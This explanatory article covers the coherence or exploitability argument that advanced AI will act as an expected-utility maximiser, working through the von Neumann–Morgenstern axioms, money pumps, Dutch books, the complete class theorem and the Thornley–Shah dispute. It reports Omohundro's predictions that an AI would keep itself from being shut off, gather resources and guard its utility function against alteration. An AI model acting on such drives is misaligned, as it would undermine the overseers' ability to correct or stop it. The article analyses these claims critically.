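# Utility functions and the exploitability argument for expected-utility maximisation in AI agents

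## The argument and the ideas it uses

The exploitability argument, also called the coherence argument, is meant to predict how advanced AI systems will make choices. Its first premise is that an agent is open to sure losses if its preferences have certain structural faults. This premise comes from decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose. The second premise is that advanced AI will avoid such losses. The conclusion is that its preferences will lack those faults and it will act as an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that gives every possible outcome a number and picks the option with the highest number on average. Philosophers and AI researchers have disputed almost every step of the argument since the late 2000s.

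AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a small example of a sure loss. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. They start with an apple and pay a trader a penny to swap it for a quince. They pay a second penny to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. They now have the fruit they began with and three pennies fewer, though they made each trade gladly and were neither deceived nor unlucky. Decision theorists call a series of trades like this a money pump.

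### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

In this argument, an agent prefers A to B if it tends to choose A when it could have either. This implies nothing about feelings, so the word can apply to a company or a program as well as to a person. The tendency has to last for a while. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) points out that if every choice counted as a separate preference, the fruit buyer might have had an orderly ranking at each moment, and nobody could ever establish anyone's ranking of more than two things. A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, A ∼ B means that it is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B ("weakly prefers") means that it either prefers A or is indifferent.

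Most choices have uncertain results, so the options an agent ranks are usually lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. For example, taking the motorway is a lottery between arriving early and sitting in a jam. The expression *p*A + (1−*p*)B stands for a lottery that yields A with probability *p* and B otherwise. Anyone can work out the probabilities on a roulette wheel, but each bettor on a horse race has to supply their own credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1.

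A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so as to represent how strongly the agent prefers them. To get the expected utility of a lottery L, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(L) = *p*₁*u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*o*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*o*ₙ)

An agent maximises expected utility if it weakly prefers L to M exactly when EU(L) is at least as large as EU(M). The philosopher Gustafsson (2022) states expected utility theory in this form in *Money-Pump Arguments*, as a claim about rational preferences.

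A bet on a fair coin pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. If an agent's utility is just its gain in pounds, the bet's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the agent accepts rather than refusing and staying at 0. But utility needn't track money. Someone who needs the £4 for the bus, and would face a long walk home without it, might assign 3 to winning and −5 to losing. The expected utility is then 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−5) = −1, so they refuse. Both agents maximise expected utility but care about different things, and the theory doesn't favour either utility function.

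The scale is arbitrary too. Doubling all of the walker's numbers makes the bet worth −2, against 0 for refusing. Adding 100 to the original numbers makes it worth 99, against 100. The walker refuses either way. In his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who popularised the exploitability argument, concludes that it is meaningless to ask how much utility a person has scored by the end of their life.

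### The four axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms below, then some utility function exists whose expected values reproduce the agent's ranking. None of the axioms refers to utility. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem.

Completeness requires that, for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. A diner who can't decide between soup and salad still satisfies this axiom if she is indifferent between them. One way to test this is to improve one option slightly. If she is indifferent, she should prefer soup with free bread to the salad. If the free bread leaves her as undecided as before, she has a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. Davidson and his co-authors asked whether it makes sense to call the Venus de Milo better than *Don Giovanni*,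 and replied that the axiom applies only within a set of comparable things. That reply is fair for a theory of rational choice, but someone who wants to predict an AI system can't narrow the set in the same way, because the system will face whatever choices come up.

Transitivity is the axiom that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. For example, a commuter who likes the train at least as much as the bus, and the bus at least as much as cycling, must like the train at least as much as cycling. The fruit buyer violates this axiom.

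Independence requires that if A ≻ B, then *p*A + (1−*p*)C ≻ *p*B + (1−*p*)C, for any C and any *p* strictly between 0 and 1. For example, suppose someone would rather win a weekend in Rome than a weekend in Oslo, and can choose between two raffle tickets. One has a one-in-ten chance of winning the Rome trip, the other has a one-in-ten chance of winning the Oslo trip, and a losing ticket of either kind gets the same box of chocolates. Independence implies that they prefer the Rome ticket, because the two tickets give the same prize nine times in ten and the Rome ticket gives a prize they like better the other time.

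Continuity requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities *p* and *q*, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that *p*A + (1−*p*)C ≻ B ≻ *q*A + (1−*q*)C. For example, A could be picking up a £20 note from across the road, B staying put without it, and C being killed by a lorry while crossing. Most people will cross a quiet street for the note but won't cross a motorway blindfolded, so there is a level of risk they accept and a level they refuse. Someone who refused at every level of risk, however small, would violate continuity.

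### Calculating, and acting as if

The representation theorem doesn't specify how an agent makes its choices. A betting program might store a table of utilities, compute the expected utility of every available bet and place the one with the highest. Another system might make the same choices by a different method, without storing any utilities, and the theorem would apply to it equally well.

Yudkowsky's illustration is a hospital administrator named Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. A $100,000 dialysis machine will save three lives, a $1 million liver transplant will save one, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses will save an expected hundred. Suppose no other way of spending the budget would save more lives. Then, setting aside options too big for what remains of his budget, an observer can find a price per life, say $500,000, such that Robert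 bought every option that cost less per life and none that cost more. Robert may never have thought of a price. He may find the idea repugnant, and have adjusted his list until he could see no way to improve it. The price also need not be unique. If everything he bought cost less than $500,000 a life and everything he refused cost more than $600,000, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

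The as-if reading is enough for predicting behaviour, and it is the safer claim because it assumes less. But some conclusions don't follow from it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, begins from the theorem that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility. It then describes machines that store their utility functions explicitly and guard them against alteration. A machine can't guard a utility function that exists only in an observer's description of the machine. Omohundro had a separate reason for expecting explicit utility functions. A system that rewrites its own code should spell out its goals, or a rewrite might change them by accident. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the axioms.

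### The premises

With these ideas in place, the argument needs three premises:

1. An agent that violates any of the four axioms is exploitable: some series of choices, each acceptable to the agent, leaves it with a sure loss.
2. Advanced AI will not be exploitable.
3. Knowing that an AI system acts as if it maximises expected utility tells us something useful about what it will do.

The first two claims imply that advanced AI will satisfy all four axioms, and by the representation theorem it will therefore act as if it maximises expected utility. The third claim is not needed to derive this conclusion, but without it we would know only that a machine maximises something and could not predict what it will do next.

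Omohundro thought we could predict a great deal about an AI agent from the fact that it maximises expected utility. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), a chess-playing program tries to keep itself running, because it can't win games once shut off, and gathers matter and energy, because having more of them makes nearly any goal easier to reach. These predictions assume a utility function about events in the world, such as the number of games won. The axioms don't supply that assumption, so any informative version of the argument needs another basis for it.

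The sources describe a "sure loss" differently. Omohundro defines exploitation as a loss of resources with no compensating benefit, by the system's own values, whether or not anyone else gains. His example is a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Gustafsson also requires that the agent end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decision problem it faced. This foreknowledge matters because anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader, and such a loss doesn't show a fault in their preferences. Yudkowsky speaks of a "dominated strategy", which is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, the reference site for which he wrote his essay, states the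 general claim that if no consistent ranking fits an agent's behaviour, the agent must be following a dominated strategy.

It is disputed whether anyone has proved that agents who don't maximise expected utility can be exploited. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that nobody has. Even Gustafsson, who defends all the axioms as requirements of rationality, offers money pumps only for completeness, transitivity and independence. His argument for continuity falls just short of being a money pump.

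### From a norm to a prediction

The idea of criticising an agent's attitudes for the losses they would cause is much older than AI. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, argued in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" that a person whose credences break the laws of probability could accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Later writers called such a set of bets a Dutch book. In his essay, Yudkowsky imagines someone who is 60% confident that a coin will land heads and 70% confident that it will land tails. That person would pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads and 70p for a ticket that pays £1 on tails. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they spend £1.30, get £1 back and lose 30p.

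An early money pump for preferences appears in the 1955 paper by Davidson and his co-authors, who credited the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the higher rank matters more to him than the extra $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. The paper's main objection to these preferences is that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally, since for every job there is another he likes better. The paper then describes how the department head could exploit him. The head takes a small bribe to move him from assistant to associate and another $25 to make him a full professor, then hints that he could have the assistant's job back for a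 further payment.

The paper uses Mr. S. as an example of how not to choose, and does not predict that professors, or anyone else, will choose better. It treats describing and predicting choices as a separate use of the same axioms, one that economists had found workable "in certain areas".

Omohundro turned the norm that agents should obey the axioms into a prediction that self-improving AI systems will come to obey them. In a 2007 talk, he said it is hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history will happen to obey a particular list of axioms. He thought he could argue more strongly from what such a system would lose by breaking them. He treated each violation as a vulnerability, a way of using up space, time, matter or energy for no benefit, and predicted that a system able to rewrite itself would remove its vulnerabilities one after another. Omohundro (2008) called the resulting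 tendencies "drives" and claimed that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

The change from norm to forecast matters because a norm can hold even if nobody obeys it. Gustafsson's case against cyclic preferences would be no weaker if psychologists found such preferences in every human being. (Omohundro himself remarks that the rational agent of economics is not a very good model of human behaviour.) But if advanced AI systems turn out to have cyclic preferences, the forecast is false, however irrational those preferences may be.

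A prediction also needs different evidence. To show that a preference is irrational, Gustafsson needs only a loss in *some possible* situation, whether or not that situation ever arises. To predict that a machine will lack the preference, one needs evidence of a process that finds the fault and removes it, and a fault that never causes a loss in practice could last indefinitely. AI Impacts notes that something may have a trait even if the trait makes it vulnerable to manipulation.

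Omohundro saw this gap and offered an answer. He described a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors had never encountered a bumper. Competition of any kind, he argued, corrects only the mistakes that get punished, whereas a system that inspects its own design can look for vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet. In the 2008 talk he said such a system will have an incentive to remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", and his answer depends heavily on that condition.

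Yudkowsky ends with a more guarded forecast that accounts for limits on computation. He grants that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems, so a real machine will fall short of it somewhere. But if the machine is far more capable than people, they won't be able to spot where. It will look to them as though it has consistent preferences, and he suggests that it may make sense for them to think about it as if it did.

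## What the theorems prove and what they assume

Supporters of the exploitability argument usually base its first premise on a group of theorems. The Arbital page on coherence theorems lists von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Cox's theorem, the Dutch book arguments and Wald's complete class theorem. Other writers add Savage's theorem and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem. To establish the premise, a theorem would have to show, without assuming orderly preferences, that an agent that avoids sure losses acts as if it maximises expected utility.

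### Theorems about preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that an agent's preferences over lotteries with known probabilities satisfy the four axioms. Their proof uses lotteries to measure how much the agent likes each outcome. Suppose an agent ranks four dinners, from best to worst, as a restaurant meal, a takeaway, leftovers and burnt toast. We give the restaurant meal a utility of 1 and the toast 0. To find the takeaway's utility, we offer the agent a choice between the takeaway and a lottery that yields the restaurant meal with probability *p* and toast otherwise. It will take the lottery when *p* is close to 1 and the takeaway when *p* is close to 0. If it is indifferent at *p* = 0.8, the takeaway has a utility of 0.8. Suppose the same test gives the leftovers 0.3.

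An even chance of takeaway or leftovers can be reduced to a lottery between the restaurant and toast. By independence, the agent won't mind if we replace each of the two dinners with the restaurant-or-toast lottery it considers equally good. The chance of the restaurant is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, which is also the gamble's expected utility. We can reduce any lottery over the four dinners in this way, and of two reduced lotteries the agent prefers the one with the better chance of the restaurant. This last preference follows from independence here, but the lecture notes *Decisions under risk* make it an axiom, called monotonicity.

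The number 0.8 exists only because the agent's preferences satisfy completeness and continuity. An agent with a preferential gap might prefer the takeaway when *p* is below 0.6, prefer the lottery when *p* is above 0.9, and have no preference in between. No single number would then describe how much it likes the takeaway. An agent that violates continuity might prefer the takeaway to any lottery with a chance of toast, however small. The test would then give the takeaway a utility of 1, the same as the restaurant's, although the agent prefers the restaurant.

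The theorem also holds in reverse, since any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. An agent that violates even one of them, such as independence, therefore isn't maximising expected utility for any utility function. But the proof doesn't involve trading, a series of choices or losses, so it doesn't show whether violating an axiom will harm the agent.

The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does not assume known probabilities. The agent ranks acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, such as a bet that pays £10 if a certain horse wins. If the agent would rather receive the £10 if one horse wins than if another does, Savage infers that it thinks the first horse is more likely to win. From enough comparisons of this kind, he derives both the agent's credences and its utilities. The Bolker-Jeffrey theorem derives them from preferences over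 propositions, including propositions about what the agent itself will do, but determines them less precisely. Both theorems assume complete and transitive preferences, and neither involves the agent losing anything.

### Theorems about belief

The physicist Richard Cox proved a theorem about degrees of belief alone, so it would apply even to an agent with no preferences. The theorem assumes, for example, that how strongly an agent believes a claim determines how strongly it believes the claim's denial. Cox concluded from this and a few similar conditions that the agent's degrees of belief, once put on a suitable scale, obey the laws of probability.

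The Dutch book theorems do involve sure loss. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and get $1 back. If both credences were 0.4, they would sell a bookmaker the same two tickets for 80 cents in total and have to pay out $1.

With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, no such trick is possible. Say the person buys *x* rain tickets at 60 cents and *y* dry tickets at 40 cents, where a negative number means that they sell. Their gain in dollars is

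if it rains: *x* − 0.6*x* − 0.4*y* = 0.4(*x* − *y*)

if it stays dry: *y* − 0.6*x* − 0.4*y* = −0.6(*x* − *y*)

If one of these is negative, the other is positive, so no combination of tickets loses money in both cases. The general theorem is that a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against an agent if and only if the agent's credences break the laws of probability.

A companion theorem covers changes of credence. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that the dawn will be cloudy and 0.4 that it will be cloudy and rain will follow. Under the standard rule, conditionalisation, they should raise their credence in rain to 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 if they see clouds. Suppose a bookmaker knows they will go to 0.6 instead. He sells them a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if it rains, and promises to refund the price if the dawn is clear. He also sells them, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if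 the dawn is cloudy. Both prices look fair to them. If the dawn is cloudy, he buys back the rain ticket for 60 cents, which is now their fair price. They lose 20 cents on that ticket and gain 10 on the other. If the dawn is clear, they get their 80 cents back but lose the 10 cents they paid for the second ticket. Either way, they lose 10 cents overall.

These theorems constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The fruit buyer may have flawless credences, since those trades involve no uncertainty. The theorems also assume that the agent will buy any ticket priced at its credence, and so already values small bets by their expected payoff. This is close to assuming expected-utility maximisation, so the theorems don't prove it.

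### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem comes closest to what the exploitability argument requires, because it links whether a choice is dominated to whether it maximises an average. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), the statistician Abraham Wald studied how to choose a procedure for drawing conclusions from data when the true state of the world is unknown. He compared procedures by their risk, which is the expected loss from wrong decisions in each possible state. The idea is easier to follow with payoffs, where more is better.

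Suppose an agent has to choose between three options without knowing whether it will be rainy or sunny. Option *a* pays 4 in rain and 0 in sunshine, option *b* pays 0 in rain and 4 in sunshine, and option *c* pays 1 in either. Neither *a* nor *b* dominates *c*, because each pays less than *c* in one kind of weather. But tossing a fair coin to choose between *a* and *b* pays 2 on average in either weather, so the coin toss dominates *c*.

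No prior (a set of credences about which state is the true one) makes *c* the best choice. Let *p* be the agent's credence in rain. The expected payoffs are 4*p* for *a*, 4(1 − *p*) for *b* and 1 for *c*. So *c* does at least as well as *a* only if *p* is 1/4 or less, and at least as well as *b* only if *p* is 3/4 or more. No value of *p* meets both conditions.

The theorem connects these two facts about *c*. On a graph of payoff in rain against payoff in sunshine, the achievable payoffs form a region without dents, because the agent can mix any two options. An undominated option lies on the region's upper-right edge. We can draw a straight line through it with no part of the region above the line or to its right, and the line's slope gives a prior under which the option is best. Point *c* lies below the line from *a* to *b*, so any line through *c* has *a* or *b* above it or to its right.

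*On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory* (Chaganty, 1986) sets out the exact conditions for a finite number of states. An undominated option is best under some prior, with no further condition on the set of achievable payoffs. For every option outside the class of prior-best options to be dominated by one inside it, the set must also have an upper-right edge, and the points on that edge must be achievable. Otherwise the payoffs might be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2 without reaching it, and every option would be worse than some other option.

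Conversely, an option that is best under a prior is undominated if the prior gives every state some probability, because a dominating option would have a higher average. This can fail if the prior gives a state zero probability. An agent that is certain of rain is indifferent between (4, 0) and (4, 3), where the payoffs are for rain and sunshine, though the second option dominates the first. But we can't exclude such priors, because some undominated options are best only under them. Suppose the agent can have any payoffs (*x*, *y*) with *x*² + *y*² ≤ 1. Then (1, 0) is undominated, because no other option yields as much in rain. Yet if the agent gives sunshine any probability, it does better by giving up a tiny amount in rain for a larger amount in sunshine. *There are no coherence theorems* presents the theorem as an equivalence between being undominated and being best under a prior without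 zeros. That is correct for a finite menu and its mixtures but not for a curved set like this one. Li and Meeden (1994), in *A minimal complete class theorem for decision problems*, work with "stepwise" procedures, which use a further prior to break ties under the first.

All of this takes the payoffs as given. Chaganty's set-up assigns every procedure a real number for its risk in each state before the first theorem. Real numbers are completely and transitively ordered, so an agent whose payoffs can be written this way already has complete and transitive preferences over what it might get in each state. If the outcomes in rain were a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and the agent had a preferential gap between them, we would have no numbers to write in the rain column.

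The theorem also requires more than an ordering. The coin toss between *a* and *b* dominates *c* only if the agent values an even chance of 4 or 0 at more than 1. A cautious agent might value it at less than 1 and keep *c*. Economists would say that this agent's utilities differ from the payoffs. They may be right, but then the utilities have to be supplied separately, and independence is one of the axioms normally used to construct them. The argument isn't completely circular, because the theorem assumes only the chances of the agent's own coin and derives the credences about the weather. But it can't produce a utility function for an agent that lacks one.

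The theorem also applies to a whole plan of action, and it rules out little when applied to one choice at a time. Suppose an agent chooses (4, 0) over (0, 4) in the morning, which makes sense if its credence in rain is at least 1/2. In the afternoon, with no new information about the same weather, it chooses (0, 3) over (4, 0), which makes sense only if its credence in rain is at most 3/7. Neither choice is dominated on its own. Together they yield (4, 3), while the two rejected options would have yielded (4, 4). So the agent has followed a dominated strategy, and no single prior fits both choices. Defenders of the exploitability argument have this kind of result in mind, and it is powerful for agents whose utilities we already know.

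The theorem's conclusion is about how an observer could describe the agent. Commenting in August 2026 on *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that such results show at most that we can represent an agent's behaviour as satisfying completeness, not that the agent should have complete preferences when it compares its options. This is a good objection to using the results as advice, but it counts for less against using them to forecast what AI systems will do, because a forecast only requires that the systems behave as if their preferences were complete.

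### The dispute over "coherence theorems"

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem states what the first premise requires, namely that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. He collected passages in which writers on AI had claimed or implied that such a theorem exists. He also denied that money-pump arguments, such as Gustafsson's, are theorems of this kind, because they depend on substantive assumptions about how agents choose.

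Thornley traced the mistake to Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). Omohundro claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities, without assuming any axioms. Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI drives builds on this derivation, and the philosopher Bales names both papers among the inspirations for the exploitability argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*.

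According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so confused the absence of cycles with transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C has no cycle of strict preferences, yet it violates transitivity. Omohundro also took any transitive relation to be a total order, one that ranks every pair of things. But the relation "is an ancestor of" is transitive and doesn't rank two sisters. Similarly, an agent can avoid every cycle while having neither a preference nor indifference between many pairs of outcomes. Such an agent won't drive in circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago, but no utility function represents its preferences.

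Thornley also complains that Omohundro ignored continuity. For choices between lotteries, Omohundro offered what he described as a simpler version of an argument by the economist Jerry Green. But Green's 1987 paper assumes three of the four axioms, including continuity, and Green claimed to have given the fourth, independence, "only a qualified bolstering". Continuity doesn't follow from the other axioms. For example, if an agent always picks the option with the lowest chance of death and considers money only to break ties, its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but no utility function with ordinary numbers fits them. *Math appendix for: "Why you must maximize expected utility"* proves results without continuity, but it too assumes completeness and transitivity.

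Much of the response to Thornley concerned his title, *There are no coherence theorems*. One commenter preferred a looser definition from Yudkowsky, on which a coherence theorem shows that agents which avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour have some kind of consistency. Another said that one might as well deny that voting impossibility theorems exist because the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem don't always hold. The looser usage is common. For example, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) applies the term to the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey. Thornley thought his own usage was standard, but replied that people could use the term however they liked and the premise would still be false. He was right about this, since renaming a theorem doesn't remove completeness from its assumptions.

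The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah proved a theorem about how much an agent would pay to move between worlds. Let *A*(*i*, *j*) be the amount of money the agent would pay to move from world *i* to world *j*, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to move. Suppose the agent would never pay a positive total for a round trip. Then if *A*(1, 2) > 0 and *A*(2, 3) > 0, *A*(3, 1) < 0. Otherwise the agent would pay to end up where it started. For example, if it would pay $3 for the first move and $2 for the second, and would make the third for nothing, the round trip would cost it $5.

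Shah noted that his theorem assumes completeness, because the function *A* assigns a price to every pair of worlds, and that it assumes these prices never change. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it only rules out cycles. For example, an agent that would have to receive a dollar to move from world 1 to world 2, and another dollar to move back, can't lose money on a round trip. But no utility function measured in dollars fits this agent, because a function that made the outward move worth −1 would make the return move worth +1.

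Shah and Thornley also disagreed about whether theorems have assumptions. Shah said that they obviously do, since a typical theorem has the form "suppose X, then Y". Thornley replied that X is only a condition. For example, "If James is a bachelor, James is unmarried" is true even if James has a wife. The disagreement matters little, because under either description a theorem of this form applies to an AI system only if X is true of that system.

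More importantly, Shah accepted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, and both accepted a corrected claim that *if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive*, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Both attributed this to the complete class theorem, though the corrected claim still slightly overstates that theorem, which also requires utilities that the agent is willing to average. They also agreed that the case for AI risk can't rest on these theorems alone and needs a separate argument that AI systems will pursue goals.

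Shah and Thornley still disagreed about how serious the omission was. Shah held that any translation of mathematics into English drops some conditions, and that readers shouldn't expect to find them all. He would have advised writers to say openly that they were assuming an AI system has preferences at all, and he had made much the same criticism himself, without tying it to the completeness axiom. Thornley thought the omission serious because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the exploitability argument is meant to establish. Thornley's position is stronger, because although dropping the condition does no harm in advice to a gambler whose preferences are already complete and transitive, in a forecast about AI it means assuming two of the four axioms that the forecast is meant to establish.

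Yudkowsky replied by supplying the missing half of the argument. He would exploit cyclic preferences just as the trader exploits the fruit buyer. If an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a cycle, and he expected the agent not to object. Once both cycles and gaps in preferences could be exploited, he thought the complete class theorem would establish the rest. He also challenged critics to describe something that steers the future powerfully and isn't open to dominated strategies, yet doesn't look like an expected-utility maximiser. The steering condition excludes things like rocks, which have no preferences to exploit.

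This reply makes the argument depend on the trades instead of the theorems. It works only if an agent with a preferential gap will accept every trade, and Thornley describes a policy that lets the agent refuse the harmful ones without acting against any of its preferences.

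## Cyclic preferences and the basic money pump

The trades are easiest to follow when the agent has no gaps in its preferences, as with the fruit buyer, who prefers the apple (A) to the pear (B), B to the quince (C) and C to A. The buyer starts with A and pays a trader a cent each time to swap A for C, C for B and B for A.

The pump works only if the agent still prefers each trade after paying the fee. If A − 3¢ stands for having A and being three cents poorer, the agent must prefer C − 1¢ to A, B − 2¢ to C − 1¢, and A − 3¢ to B − 2¢. The agent could escape by never paying for anything. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would pay at least a tiny amount to get it. The philosopher Tom Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) describes an ice-cream seller who lets his customer name her own price, as long as she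 pays something.

Someone can have cyclic preferences without being confused if they compare options in several respects, as the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz explains in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). Suppose a buyer prefers whichever of two laptops wins on at least two of three criteria. From best to worst, the laptops rank A, B, C on price, B, C, A on weight and C, A, B on battery life. Then A beats B on price and battery life, B beats C on price and weight, and C beats A on weight and battery life. Each criterion gives an orderly ranking, but the buyer's overall preferences are cyclic. Rabinowicz constructs a case with a hundred options and a hundred criteria in which every step round the cycle is an improvement on ninety-nine of the criteria. An AI system designed to compare options this way could have cyclic preferences too.

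### Agents that see the trades coming

The trader's scheme works if the agent treats each offer as the only one it will get. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a customer who sees what is going on can stop trading. An agent that plans carefully still accepts the first swap. It uses backward induction, which means working out what it would do at the last offer and using that prediction to decide about the offer before.

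At the third offer the agent would have B − 2¢ and would trade it for A − 3¢. At the second offer it would therefore refuse, because accepting leads to A − 3¢ and it prefers the C − 1¢ it already has. So accepting the first offer leaves it with C − 1¢, which it prefers to A. It pays one cent for C and makes no further trades. Rabinowicz shows that if a refusal ends the trading, an agent that plans like this never finishes with something it likes less than what it started with, because it foresees where the first trade will lead and makes that trade only if it prefers the result.

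An agent that plans without this kind of prediction can still be exploited. It might survey all the possible results, decide to aim for B, and make the first two swaps. But when the third offer comes, it will prefer A − 3¢ to the B − 2¢ it has, and will accept.

Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight stops the pump, but in 1997 he found a version that works despite foresight. In this version, the trader makes exactly three offers in total and repeats any offer the agent refuses. What the agent ends up with depends only on how many offers it accepts: A for none, C − 1¢ for one, B − 2¢ for two and A − 3¢ for three. The agent always prefers the result of one more trade, so it will accept the last offer whatever it has by then. Refusing an earlier offer therefore only reduces the total number of trades by one. At the first offer, the agent can accept and end with A − 3¢, or refuse and end with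 B − 2¢. It prefers A − 3¢, so it accepts all three offers, even though it foresees the outcome.

This pump is vulnerable because, to decide about the first offer, the agent has to predict what it would do after choices that it considers mistakes. An agent that has just made a mistake has some reason to expect another, and Gustafsson describes how such doubts could block the pump. Suppose the agent predicts that it would mistakenly keep C if it accepted the first offer, but would choose well and finish with B if it refused. It prefers B to C, so it refuses and never pays to get back to A. Since it predicts mistakes only after a choice that it doesn't make, nothing proves the prediction wrong.

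Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, remove this weak point by changing the order of the offers. The agent starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

```
Offer 1: pay a cent and keep A
 ├─ accept → A − 1¢
 └─ refuse → Offer 2: swap A for B
              ├─ accept → B
              └─ refuse → Offer 3: swap A for C
                           ├─ accept → C
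                           └─ refuse → A
```

At offer 3 the agent would take C, so offer 2 is effectively a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. Offer 1 is therefore effectively a choice between A − 1¢ and B. The agent prefers A − 1¢, so it pays a cent for A, which it already had.

The argument doesn't require predicting what the agent would do after a mistake. Suppose refusing offer 1 is rational. Then the agent reaches offer 2 without having made a mistake, so it still reasons well and expects to keep doing so. If refusing offer 2 were also rational, the agent would expect to take C at offer 3. But it prefers B to C, so it takes B at offer 2. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to B. Since the agent prefers A − 1¢ to B, refusing offer 1 is not rational, which contradicts the supposition.

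The loss can be much larger than a cent. Suppose the agent would always pay one cent more to move a step round the cycle, however much it is already paying. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the series to about a hundred million offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before. By the same reasoning, the agent accepts the first offer and pays $1,000,000.02 to keep A. It pays because of how it would respond to the later offers, even though they are never made.

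Gustafsson accepts that paying at offer 1 makes sense given the agent's preferences, since the agent can't rely on itself to turn down B and C later. He criticises the preferences themselves, because the cycle is the reason the agent can't rely on itself. He still has to assume that the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, that its preferences stay the same, and that at each offer it considers only what it can still get, whatever it planned earlier. Defenders of resolute choice, the policy of making a plan and keeping to it, reject the last assumption.

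Dougherty's own pump doesn't use backward induction. His customer prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate, and she owns a pint of each. The seller offers her strawberry for vanilla and a fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Each swap improves what she ends up with, whichever of the others she makes, so she makes all three. She then has a pint of each flavour, as before, and less money. This works only if her preference between two pints doesn't depend on what else she owns, and if making one swap doesn't influence whether she makes the others. Someone whose preferences are cyclic for single pints but not for larger collections would avoid the loss.

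### From acyclicity to transitivity

These pumps target cycles of strict preference. As Thornley pointed out in criticising Omohundro, an agent can violate transitivity without having such a cycle. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C might be indifferent between A and C, or have a preferential gap between them. It may then turn down C at offer 3, in which case the prediction that the rest of the pump depends on fails.

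Gustafsson turns indifference into a cycle. The agent prefers A to B by some margin, so it also prefers A − 1¢ to B. If it is indifferent between A and C, it should prefer C to A − 1¢, because A − 1¢ is a cent worse than A. Since it also prefers B to C, its preferences among A − 1¢, B and C form a cycle, and the money pump works again.

But the assumption that a cent tips the balance is itself a special case of transitivity, as Gustafsson acknowledges, and some people seem to violate it. Consider a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but she can tell one from three and prefers three. She is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, which violates transitivity. Gustafsson's second method works on her by means of lotteries. Suppose that a die decides how many lumps she gets, and that she can have any of these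 tickets:

| Ticket | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Y | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
| Z | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

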